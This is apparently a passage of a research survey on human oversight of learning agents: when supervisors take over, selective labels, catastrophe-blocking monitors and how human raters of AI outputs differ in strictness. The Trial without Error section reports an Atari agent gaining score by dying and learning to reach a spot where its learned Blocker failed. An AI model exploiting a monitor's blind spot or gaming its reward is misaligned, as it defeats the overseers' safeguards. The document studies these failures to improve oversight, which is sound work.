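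In the blind-spot study, a lenient overseer's corrections worked better than a strict one's, but the study used them to train a monitor, which only has to recognize danger. HG-DAgger trains the robot to act, and an early takeover gives the robot an example of how to correct a small error while it is still easy to fix.

People also become slower to intervene as they come to trust a robot. Zhu and colleagues built this into their procedure by raising the target threshold as the robot improved. People supervising simulated cars intervened late even without being told to. Some failed to react in time, while others saw the car slowly making a mistake and waited to see whether it would recover. A lack of intervention late in training may therefore be weaker evidence of good driving than a lack of intervention at the start.

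Their remedy is to record how late each takeover was. The supervisor picks one of four levels, either immediately or after all the driving is over:

1. The car made a minor mistake, such as slowing slightly.
2. It made a serious mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps, or missed a clear opportunity to complete the task.
3. It would have crashed without immediate action.
4. It had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to prevent it.

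These levels serve as the threshold α. If a stretch of driving *i* led to a takeover at threshold α_i, its total cost must have been above α_i. If another stretch *j* passed without a takeover at threshold α_j, its cost was at most α_j. So whenever α_i is at least as high as α_j,

cost(i) > α_i ≥ α_j ≥ cost(j)

and *i* must be the worse of the two. A takeover at level 3 therefore shows that a stretch was worse than one that passed at level 1. A takeover at level 1 reveals nothing about its rank against a stretch that passed at level 3, because either could have a cost of 2. The most useful evidence comes from a strict supervisor's silence, which shows that the driving was very good, and a lenient supervisor's takeover, which shows that it was very bad.

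The researchers then train a cost function to agree with these comparisons. If C_i and C_j are its total costs for the two stretches, the modeled probability that *i* is worse is

e^(C_i) / (e^(C_i) + e^(C_j))

Training raises this probability for each known comparison. Several thresholds together indicate how bad the driving is, whereas a single one would only divide it into acceptable and unacceptable. Comparisons alone do not fix the scale of the costs well, because adding the same amount to every step's cost leaves every comparison unchanged. The researchers therefore also disturb some of the supervisor's actions by random amounts and train the function to predict a cost equal to the size of each disturbance. Finally, they train the car to keep its cost low in every situation and to imitate the supervisor wherever the supervisor was in control.

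Human experts supervised the three driving tasks. "Failed" means that the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: failed | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failed | Intersection: completed | Intersection: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (copies takeovers) | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Spencer and colleagues' method | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
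| Separate human comparisons | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |

On the highway, the car failed every time when silence was treated as approval. Late takeovers left stretches of bad driving labeled "good enough", and the car drove faster than under any other method in the table. Zhu and colleagues tried several versions of this method, but labeling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad did not work either, because many of those steps were harmless. On the roundabout, treating silence as approval led to fewer failures than HG-DAgger.

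The advantage of recording the threshold also varied, from large on the highway to moderate on the roundabout and small at the intersection, where stuck vehicles often blocked the road and limited how many drives any method could complete. The highway data contained over 2,200 takeovers, the most of any task, which favors a method that learns from takeovers. The method also used extra drives without a supervisor, in which every crash automatically counted as level 4. Without those drives, it still covered 833 units of distance and failed 50% of the time.

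Performance dropped when the threshold was recorded less accurately. When the researchers replaced the level the supervisor reported with the level they had asked the supervisor to aim for, the distance fell from 928 to 706 and failures rose from 34% to 58%. These results were still better than those of the other methods. Leaving out the disturbed actions was worse, with a distance of 381 and failures in 99% of drives, so the comparisons alone were not enough to produce a usable cost function.

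On Humanoid, with a simulated supervisor and only 150 takeovers, the method's reward was 3,863, compared with 3,344 for HG-DAgger and 2,433 for Spencer and colleagues' method. The separate comparisons reached 3,739, and the difference from 3,863 is well within the variation between runs.

### How well people act once they take over

Several of these methods assume that the supervisor acts well after taking over. Spencer and colleagues' car copies the supervisor's actions, and Zhu and colleagues assign them a cost of zero. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked the assumption on the same eight participants, who took control of the robot arm with a 3D mouse. They scored each action by

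steps to the goal after this action / steps to the goal after the best action

where the steps are estimates from a policy trained on the task. A score of 1 is optimal. Actions during takeovers averaged 3.16, while human demonstrations of the same tasks averaged 1.91. By the researchers' estimate, 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections.

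The ratio exaggerates errors made close to the goal. An action that adds two steps scores 3 if the best action leaves one step to go, but only 1.04 if the best action leaves 50. People also take over when the robot is stuck, in positions a demonstrator may rarely reach. Some of the difference between 3.16 and 1.91 may therefore come from where people took over rather than how skillfully they acted. Inexperience is a less likely explanation, because the participants were familiar with controlling robots remotely.

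Stepping in early is harder to justify when the supervisor's corrections are clumsy. Early takeovers worked better in the Humanoid experiment, but the corrections there came from a capable expert program. A strict person interrupts a robot that is doing almost as well as possible, and may replace its action with a worse one. An awkward correction is more likely to be an improvement when a lenient person waits until the robot is in serious trouble. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing strict and lenient human supervisors.

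One method, RLIF, learns from when people step in and ignores how well they act. Luo and colleagues tested it in simulation with a two-legged walker, on a scale where 100 is the performance of a reference expert. Their supervisor scored only about 20 when it controlled the walker, but could judge accurately when the robot was doing badly. With this supervisor, RLIF reached 103, while HG-DAgger, which copied the supervisor's poor actions, reached 12. RLIF reached only 19 when the takeovers came at random times, and 34 when the supervisor's judgment came from a poor performer's data. RLIF can therefore cope with a supervisor who acts badly, but it needs one who can judge accurately how well the robot is doing.

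A real robot arm trained with RLIF and a human operator inserted a peg in all 20 trials after about 20 minutes of training, and unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. The operator intervened when the robot appeared to be performing suboptimally, which is close to the rule RLIF assumes. In a later comparison by Teegavarapu and colleagues, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn within the available practice time.

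The best method in that comparison was the researchers' own, Q-OIL, which uses takeovers to guide the robot's exploration. It gives the robot a small bonus for the actions taken during a takeover, while the ordinary task reward determines what counts as success. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus loses its influence, so the robot can eventually outperform the person.

The bonus could teach the robot to value the mistakes that made the person step in, because reinforcement learning normally passes credit back to whatever led to a reward. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value, one with the bonus and one without, and using only the second to judge future states. In tests on a real two-armed robot under human supervision, Q-OIL completed 50% of attempts to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket and 70% of attempts to pour coffee beans from a test tube. A method that combined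 reinforcement learning with copying the supervisor's actions completed 0% and 30%, and needed the supervisor in control more of the time.

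## What does stepping in keep a monitor from seeing?

When a supervisor takes over from a robot, the data can't show what the robot would have done next or what would have happened as a result. This is true even if the supervisor's judgment is accurate and failures are common. A lenient supervisor records more of these outcomes than a strict one but runs a higher risk of harm.

Suppose a car drifts from the middle of its lane towards a curb 60 cm away, moving 5 cm at each step. One supervisor takes over at 10 cm of drift and another at 50 cm. Their verdicts give a monitor these labels:

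| Drift | Strict supervisor | Lenient supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 cm | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 10 cm | Flag | Acceptable |
| 15–45 cm | No label | Acceptable |
| 50 cm | No label | Flag |
| 55–60 cm | No label | No label |

If a gust of wind later pushes the car 30 cm off course, the strict supervisor's monitor has to extrapolate. It will flag the position if it has learned that more drift is worse. But at 30 cm the camera may show a curb that never appeared in the training data, and then the monitor might or might not flag the position.

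The strict supervisor's data also don't show what would have happened without a takeover. Suppose the car reaches 10 cm of drift 100 times and would return to the middle by itself in 90 of them. The lenient supervisor's data contain 90 recoveries and 10 takeovers. The strict supervisor's data contain 100 takeovers, with no sign of which ten were necessary. To get this information, the lenient supervisor accepts a smaller safety margin, taking over when the car is two steps from the curb instead of ten.

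### Carrying labels past the takeover

In the Catcher game, the overseer's corrections kept the agent away from bad fruit. The monitor therefore had few examples of those positions, and the agent did badly when a game began with the paddle near bad fruit. To measure the effect of this steering, Ramakrishnan and colleagues had the overseer label the agent's moves without changing them. The agent earned a much higher reward with the resulting monitor. Doing this on a real road would mean letting the car crash, so the researchers used the result only for comparison.

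They addressed this by predicting where the agent would have gone. They used the corrections to estimate a transition model, T(o, a, o′), which gives the chance that action *a* in situation *o* leads to situation *o′*. After each flag, they used the model to project the agent's path a few steps forward and flagged the situations along it as well. In the driving example, projecting three steps would extend the strict supervisor's flag at 10 cm to 15, 20 and 25 cm.

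In Catcher, the carried labels raised the agent's reward to about the level it reached with uncorrected play, but without the dangerous behavior. In Flappy Bird, the agent had earned much less reward with ordinary corrections than it would have by always asking for help, and the carried labels reduced that gap.

The carried flags can be wrong. If the car recovers from nine drifts in ten, most of the flags at 25 cm mark a position it would never have reached. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept slight excess caution. Catcher also suits the method because good fruit falls on the right of the screen too, so the data already show how the paddle moves close to a fruit. But if the overseer always takes the wheel at 10 cm, there are no data on how the car moves at 30 cm. When real data are scarce, the researchers suggest borrowing the transition model from the simulator.

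They also added corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations, 250 labels in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird. In both games, the agent earned more than it did with demonstrations alone.

### Selective labels

Court records have the same kind of gap. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant on bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. Doctors often confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test, and medical researchers have long studied this as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the other fields where the problem arises.

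A model trained on released defendants estimates how likely someone is to fail *given that a judge released them*, which may differ from the risk for defendants in general. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that predicting the judge's decision is easier, because the records contain a decision for everyone. Similarly, a monitor that predicts takeovers has a label for every action the supervisor saw, but a monitor that predicts crashes has no labels for the actions the supervisor stopped.

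Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges to get around the problem. Suppose a court assigns defendants to two judges at random:

| Judge | Defendants | Released | Failed after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (lenient) | 1,000 | 900 | 180 |
| B (strict) | 1,000 | 800 | 140 |

Their method, called contraction, tests whether a risk model would choose better than Judge B:

1. Take the most lenient judge, A, and the 900 defendants A released, whose outcomes are all on record.
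2. Rank these 900 by the model's estimate of their risk.
3. On paper, return the riskiest to jail until the release rate matches Judge B's. This removes 100 people.
4. Count the failures among the 800 who remain and divide by A's whole caseload. If 60 of the 100 removed had failed, 120 failures remain, or 12%.
5. Compare this with B's failure rate, which is 14%.

The model appears to choose better than B. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) reports that Lakkaraju and colleagues, and Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018, used contraction to show that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending.

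Contraction can test only rules stricter than the most lenient judge. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same limit while consulting on small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there was no record to check when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved.

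By the same logic, developers could use the lenient driving supervisor's data to assess a 10 cm rule, but could not use the strict supervisor's data to assess a 50 cm rule. However, a drive involves many decisions, and an earlier takeover would change everything after it. The lenient data show what the car does if nobody stops it at 10 cm, but not how the rest of the drive would go after a takeover at that point.

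### What contraction assumes

The comparison requires the judges to have similar caseloads, which random assignment provides. It also requires a defendant's behavior to depend on whether they are released, not on which judge or program made the decision or what happens to other defendants.

A less obvious assumption is that the model would also jail the 100 people Judge A jailed. It might instead release 40 of them and jail 40 of the people A released. If ten of the people it jails had failed after A released them, 110 known failures remain. Anywhere from none to all of the 40 people it releases might fail, so its true failure rate lies between 11% and 15%. Judge B's 14% falls within that range, so the model may be no better than B.

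D’Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate this uncertainty when both kinds of error matter. If jailing someone needlessly costs ℓ times as much as releasing someone who fails, the range for the difference in cost between the model and the judge has width

(1 + ℓ) × P(judge jails, model would release)

In the example that share is 4%, so if the two errors cost the same, the range is 8 percentage points wide.

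Data from two sets of decisions can narrow the range. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applicants to strict or permissive loan officers, and a model would approve 80% of all applicants. Among the permissive officers' applicants, 55% are approved by both the officer and the model and repay, while 12% are approved by both and default. The officers reject the other 13% whom the model would approve, so whether they would repay is unknown. If the lender used only the model, between 12% and 25% of all applicants would therefore get a loan and default. Among the strict officers' applicants, 60% are approved by both and repay. That leaves at most 20% whom the model would approve and who would default, so the range narrows to 12–20%.

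This works because the strict officers are better at spotting people who repay. If they approved only a subset of the people the permissive officers approve, their data would add nothing. A strict overseer's data also add nothing when the two overseers differ only in their acceptance threshold, since the lenient one's data already cover everything the strict one accepts.

Comparing two judges is easier than comparing either with a model. For every 100 defendants, Judge A releases ten more than Judge B, and four more of those released fail, so six more people go free without harm. A's leniency is worthwhile if needlessly jailing someone is more than two-thirds as bad as releasing someone who fails. This conclusion doesn't depend on what the people in jail would have done. A developer could choose between a strict and a lenient overseer in the same way, provided both supervise similar cases.

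Chen, Li and Mao regard contraction as a heuristic and ask what the differences between judges can reveal in principle. Let D be 1 if the judge releases the defendant, Y be 1 if the defendant would fail, and Z be the judge. Among defendants with the same recorded features, *x*, the share who would fail if released is

η(x) = Cov(DY, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. If all the defendants in the example have the same recorded features, this is the difference in failures divided by the difference in releases, or 4/10 = 40%. But that is impossible. Even if all 100 people Judge A jailed would have failed, the total would be only 280 in 1,000.

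The formula holds only if, among defendants with the same recorded features, the effect of a judge's leniency on the chance of release is unrelated to the defendant's risk. But lenient and strict judges tend to disagree about borderline cases, which are riskier than average. Chen, Li and Mao call the assumption overly strong and derive bounds that hold when it fails. In the example, the share lies between 18% and 28%.

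Differences in leniency between judges don't help with defendants whom every judge jails. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. They propose using the experts' decision as the label when a model of those decisions estimates a less than 5% chance of observing an outcome. This assumes that experts are right when they all agree.

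The researchers tested the method on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. They used only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Adding labels for the calls that workers confidently dismissed made little difference to overall performance, probably because there were few such calls. In a partly synthetic version with many confident dismissals, a model trained only on investigated cases failed to recognize that the dismissed cases were low-risk. Tests on investigated cases alone did not reveal the problem. An AI monitor could have a similar weakness in situations where every overseer steps in, and a test on the overseers' data would miss it too.

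### A blocker that ran short of catastrophes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an early monitor on human interventions. For about four hours, a person watched an agent learn an Atari game and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. This overseer was very lenient, tolerating bad play and stopping only actions that would be unacceptable under any circumstances. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over from the person.

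In Pong, the researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The Blocker prevented every one, even when they paired it with an agent that had learned to seek out that area. It needed only 120 examples, but the human time required to collect them was

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

Collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took about 4.4 hours, because a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The agent still needed a Blocker, because further training sometimes undid this learning, and it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 games.

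Road Runner was harder. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment, which let it replay the first level, and the researchers counted any death on that level as a catastrophe. An early Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the Blocker failed there because the corner looked unlike the other positions. Label errors also contributed. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without oversight, it was 0.005.

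### Recovering the missing data

The easiest remedy is to review blocked actions later. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a program could block any action that seems to lead somewhere unfamiliar and send it to a person to judge when convenient. The reviewer could also label dangerous actions separately from merely clumsy ones, so that developers have verdicts at more than one threshold. However, later review doesn't show what the blocked actions would have caused or what situations would have followed.

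Varying the threshold can provide both. On a random tenth of drives, in a place where hitting the curb would do little damage, the driving supervisor might let the car drift 50 cm before stepping in. If 200 drifts reached 10 cm, the supervisor would let about 20 continue, and perhaps two of those would reach 50 cm. Counting each of the two ten times, because only a tenth of drives use the later threshold, gives an estimate of 20 dangerous drifts in 200. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

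This is easier when the overseer is a program. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lets a learned program decide when to take over from a robot, with a human as backup. Developers could set such a program's threshold exactly. They could also run it on past drives to see where it would have intervened. D'Amour notes that human decisions can't be rerun this way.

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, studied how the threshold should change over time when each acceptance provides a label. If we ignore individual differences, the best policy starts lenient and becomes stricter as labels accumulate, because an early label can improve more of the later decisions. Robot supervisors tend to start strict and become more lenient as they come to trust the robot. Their early caution is reasonable if an untrained robot can do serious damage, but it leaves the least data about the period when the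 robot makes the most mistakes.

Developers need simulation to collect examples of outcomes that are too harmful to allow even once. They can let a simulated car continue past the point where an overseer would have taken over, or train an agent to seek out catastrophes so that the monitor has many examples to learn from. But a simulator can reproduce only the dangers its designers included. If it contains no ambulances, the monitor will have no examples of a car failing to pull over for one.

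## How much do human raters differ in strictness, and can it be told apart from error?

Human raters who judge the same AI outputs can differ widely in how many they flag. Telling strictness from error requires evidence beyond these counts, such as repeated ratings of the same output or correct answers for a sample.

### How examiners model severity

The mark an essay gets depends partly on who marks it. Researchers in educational testing often handle this with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives it as

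log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

P(k) is the probability that a rater awards category *k*. If *k* is 4 on a five-point scale, the left-hand side compares the chance of a 4 with the chance of a 3. On the right, θ is the quality of the work, δ the difficulty of the question, λ the rater's severity and τ_k the difficulty of the step up to category *k*. All four are on the same scale, so a harsher rater lowers a candidate's chance of a higher score exactly as a harder question would.

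When raters score harm, higher categories usually mean more harm, and θ is the harmfulness of the output. This reverses the meaning of λ's sign, so a rater with a high λ is lenient because they are less inclined to rate outputs as harmful.

Suppose two raters check 1,000 chatbot replies and either flag or pass each one. With a single question and a single step, δ and τ can both be zero. Let leniency, λ, be 0 for the strict rater and 3 for the lenient one, and let severity, θ, be 3 for severe replies, 0 for moderate ones and −3 for mild ones.

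| Replies | Number | Strict rater flags | Lenient rater flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | 150 | 95% | 50% |
| Middling | 480 | 50% | 5% |
| Mild | 370 | 5% | 0.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 40% | 10% |

The strict rater's odds of flagging any given reply are about 20 times the lenient rater's, but both rank the three kinds of reply in the same order. If chance played no part, and the strict rater flagged the worst 400 of 1,000 replies and the lenient rater the worst 100, they would agree on 70% of replies. Cohen's kappa would be only 0.29, even though they ranked all the replies in the same order.

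A computer estimates the terms by finding the values that make the recorded ratings most probable. This requires overlap in the replies that raters score. If the strict rater and the lenient rater scored entirely different batches, the strict rater's scores might be lower because those replies were worse.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the standard model assumes all raters are equally consistent, which may be unrealistic. Someone who flagged 40% of the replies above at random would get the same λ as the strict rater, because once the harmfulness of the replies is known, the estimate depends only on the rater's number of flags. But the model would fit the random rater's flags poorly, since they would flag about 40% of the mild replies, where the model predicts 5%. Researchers can use such misfits to find unreliable raters, or use a generalized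 model that lets consistency vary between raters.

### Correcting evaluations of AI outputs

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 methods on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, using a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement between raters was poor to moderate, with a weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.50. Most raters had a severity near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale (centrality). To separate this from severity, the researchers gave each rater their own steps, τ.

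The correction changed the ranking of the methods. The T5 model had the highest average score of the AI systems. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent how the models compare.

There are reasons to doubt that severity explains the change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every method's average by a similar amount. The researchers also could not estimate a joint model and had to fit each method separately, so the resulting scales may not share a zero point. There is also no independent measure of quality to show which ranking is right.

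A single severity score for each rater can also hide differences in strictness from one question to another. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared language models with the people who had labeled a large collection of social media comments for hate speech. The form asked ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. A scale built from nine language models' answers alone ordered the comments much as the human scale did (correlation 0.92). But a comment had to be far more severe for the models to report dehumanization, violence or genocide than for people to do so. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more lenient. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these models, and adjusted only for its average strictness, would still get fewer flags for the gravest content than people would give.

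### Offsets and slopes in human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a chatbot with a reward model that predicts people's ratings of its replies. The reward model usually pools everyone's ratings. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, instead adjusted its predictions to each person:

score = a × reward + b + error

The offset, *b*, is how high a person's scores are in general, and the slope, *a*, is how much their score rises when the reward model's prediction does. With few ratings per person, both estimates are noisy, so Raj moves them towards the average for all raters. The weight on a person's own estimate is

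B / (B + V)

where B is the variance of the true values between people and V is the variance due to sampling. If B is 100 and V is 300, the weight is a quarter, and someone whose ratings suggest an offset 20 points above average gets one 5 points above.

Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. For 1,394 raters, the typical prediction error fell from 25.52 points with one line for everybody to 23.33 with a separate line for each rater, a reduction of 8.58%. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The differences this method can capture are therefore mostly in how generous raters are overall, and they account for only about 16% of the squared error. The rest includes the reward model's mistakes, differences in taste, and raters' inconsistency.

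Adjusting the predicted scores for each rater did not change how often the reward model picked the better of two replies, which stayed at 68.3%, because raising or stretching all of one person's predicted scores keeps them in the same order. The adjustment would matter to a developer who turned scores into labels. With a cut-off of 50, a reply that an average rater scores at 55 passes, but a rater whose offset is 10 points lower would score it at 45, so it would fail.

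The method also reduced the error by 9.66% on harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Because the requests were the same, a difference between two people's averages cannot come from the material. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while those who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. But personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. In PRISM, gender was the only one of six characteristics with a clear relation to the offset, and it accounted for under 2% of the variation. A developer will therefore have to measure a rater's strictness rather than infer it from personal traits.

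Offsets and slopes assume that everybody uses a shifted or stretched version of one scale. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, drop that assumption. They ask whether a rater's higher scores go to content that is more likely to be unsafe, and whether unsafe content outscores safe content. What counts as unsafe comes either from trained raters who follow written guidelines or from the rest of the crowd. The measure for the second question is

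Σ P(score = s | unsafe) × P(score < s | safe)

summed over all scores *s*. This is the chance that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one. A strict rater who gives safe items a 2 and unsafe ones a 3 or 4 gets full marks, since only the order counts. Ties earn nothing, however. A rater who uses only 0 and 4, and picks the right end 80% of the time, gets 0.64, although the area under the ROC curve would be 0.80.

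Mishra and colleagues developed these measures to compare how demographic groups use a severity scale. The measures can show whether a group that gives few high scores still distinguishes worse content from better. A low result is harder to interpret, because the group may be insensitive to severity or may disagree with the reference about what is harmful.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Discarding erratic raters ought to clean the data without changing the standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, report that it changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. They used the PluriHarms ratings, which they sorted into themes such as child harm and privacy. For each rater and theme they calculated

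inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from the same number of their scores drawn at random

They split the raters into halves at the median for consistency, then repeatedly drew five raters from each half and five from the whole group. A request counted as harmful if most of the five rated it on the harmful side of 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) compared with drawing from the whole group. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The reported 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, so removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. A typical dataset would probably show a smaller change, because Li, Mire and colleagues had deliberately chosen borderline requests, aiming for 64% from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

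It is also doubtful that the discarded raters were erratic. A theme can contain both mild and grave requests. Someone who scores a mild question about children's safety at 20 and a grave one at 95 has a large variance within the theme, while someone who gives 90 to anything involving children has a small one. People may therefore get a worse ratio because they distinguish mild requests from grave ones. This could help explain why the study's less consistent half rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. Whatever the cause, removing these people makes the panel stricter as well as more uniform.

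Repeated ratings are better evidence of error. In PRISM, people gave scores at least 15 points apart to 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. No fixed threshold, strict or lenient, would produce such scores. But consistency checks won't catch a rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time.

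### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement between raters. Raters may do the task incorrectly, which calls for better training and quality control. The safety policy may be unclear, in which case the developer should rewrite it. Or raters may hold different values, and the developer then has to decide whose views should count.

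To tell differences in strictness from error, the researchers learn a simple set of rules from each person's labels. They first mark every conversation for concepts such as "user asks for advice" or "model changes the subject". A program then looks for combinations of concepts that predict the rater's "unsafe" labels. Finally, the researchers compare the rater's rules with those learned from safety experts' labels, and any rule found only in the rater's set shows where the rater and the experts differ.

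They applied this to DICES, a set of 350 conversations that 123 people had each labeled for the safety of the chatbot's replies. Some raters mistakenly judged the whole conversation, so their rules depended on harmful messages from the user even where the chatbot had replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both responses safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them. The researchers also found differences between groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly, then changed the subject. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

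Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on five language models acting as raters. The rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the models' verdicts, but often only about half to three-quarters of their "unsafe" verdicts. In another test, the researchers told one simulated rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the learned rules revealed both instructions. When the researchers edited unsafe texts to remove whatever the rules had picked out, the rater's new verdict matched the rules' prediction in most cases.

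These tests show that the method can find where raters differ. The researchers still have to decide why, by reading the rules and judging whether each looks like a mistake, a gap in the policy or a difference in values. They acknowledge that unclear policy and different values are often hard to separate, since clarifying a policy may mean choosing between values. Strictness adds another difficulty, because a rater who dislikes evasive replies no more than the experts do, but is less tolerant in general, may get the same extra rule as someone who considers evasion a serious harm.

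### More flags and more misses

Skill can also change how often people flag, even when they agree completely about what counts as a failure and how bad each kind of error is. Two of the overseers in the introduction to signal detection had the same neutral criterion but d′ values of 1.5 and 3.0. If one action in ten is a failure and both overseers consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the neutral criterion is the best policy for both, but they still flag at different rates.

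| Overseer | Hits | False alarms | Actions flagged | Failures missed, per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled (d′ = 1.5) | 77% | 23% | 28% | 23 |
| More skilled (d′ = 3.0) | 93% | 7% | 15% | 7 |

The less skilled overseer flags almost twice as many actions and so looks much stricter. If both considered a miss no worse than a false alarm, the less skilled overseer would look more lenient, because their best policy would flag about 4% of actions while the more skilled overseer's would flag about 9%.

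Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied whether strictness can be told apart from error among radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia in the US veterans' health system. Which radiologist read a patient's X-ray depended largely on who was working, so the radiologists had similar mixes of patients.

The researchers counted a miss when a radiologist did not diagnose pneumonia but the patient received that diagnosis within days. They could not tell directly which positive diagnoses were wrong. But if *d* is a radiologist's diagnosis rate, *m* the share of all patients with a missed case and *S* the share who really have pneumonia, then

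hit rate = (S − m) / S

false-alarm rate = (d + m − S) / (1 − S)

Random assignment makes *S* the same for every radiologist, so *S* is the only unknown needed to plot all of them by hits and false alarms.

The argument about skill does not depend on *S*. If radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more patients would catch every case the others caught, and perhaps some more, so they would miss the same number or fewer. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often, which differences in threshold alone cannot explain.

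Radiologists varied widely. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%. In the researchers' model, radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, and the less skilled ones compensate by diagnosing on weaker evidence. Differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the evidence that skill differs depends mainly on the random assignment and on later diagnoses being a fair record of misses.

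The same test would work for AI raters. A developer could assign outputs to raters at random and have experts check a sample of the outputs each rater passed. If the raters who flag the most outputs also miss the most unsafe ones, their high flag rates partly reflect difficulty telling safe outputs from unsafe ones. A standard Rasch model has no term for rater skill, so it would attribute the difference to severity.

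### Whether to correct the differences

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue for correcting for rater strictness, because two AI models of equal quality should not get different scores when one had a harsher rater. This is persuasive when a written standard exists and the raters' job is to apply it, but the correction does not supply the standard. Rasch models commonly set the zero point of the strictness scale at the average rater. In the earlier example, a rater halfway between the strict and the lenient one would flag about 21% of the replies. If the developer hired a second lenient rater, the average would move and the corrected standard would flag about 17%, even though no rater had changed their mind.

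Forcing raters to flag at the same rate can also do harm when they differ in skill. If the less skilled overseer in the last table had to flag 15% of actions instead of 28%, their misses would rise from 23 to about 41 per 1,000. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm from their errors would rise by about 12%. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu likewise found that improving radiologists' skill would do more good than a uniform rule for diagnosis.

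Li, Mire and colleagues, by contrast, treat disagreement about harm as information that averaging destroys. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules for content they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A classifier trained on majority votes would not learn those rules. They suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's. Each rule can only mark content as unsafe, so adding rules can make the standard stricter but never more lenient. The method therefore ignores the views of any group that is more permissive than the majority.

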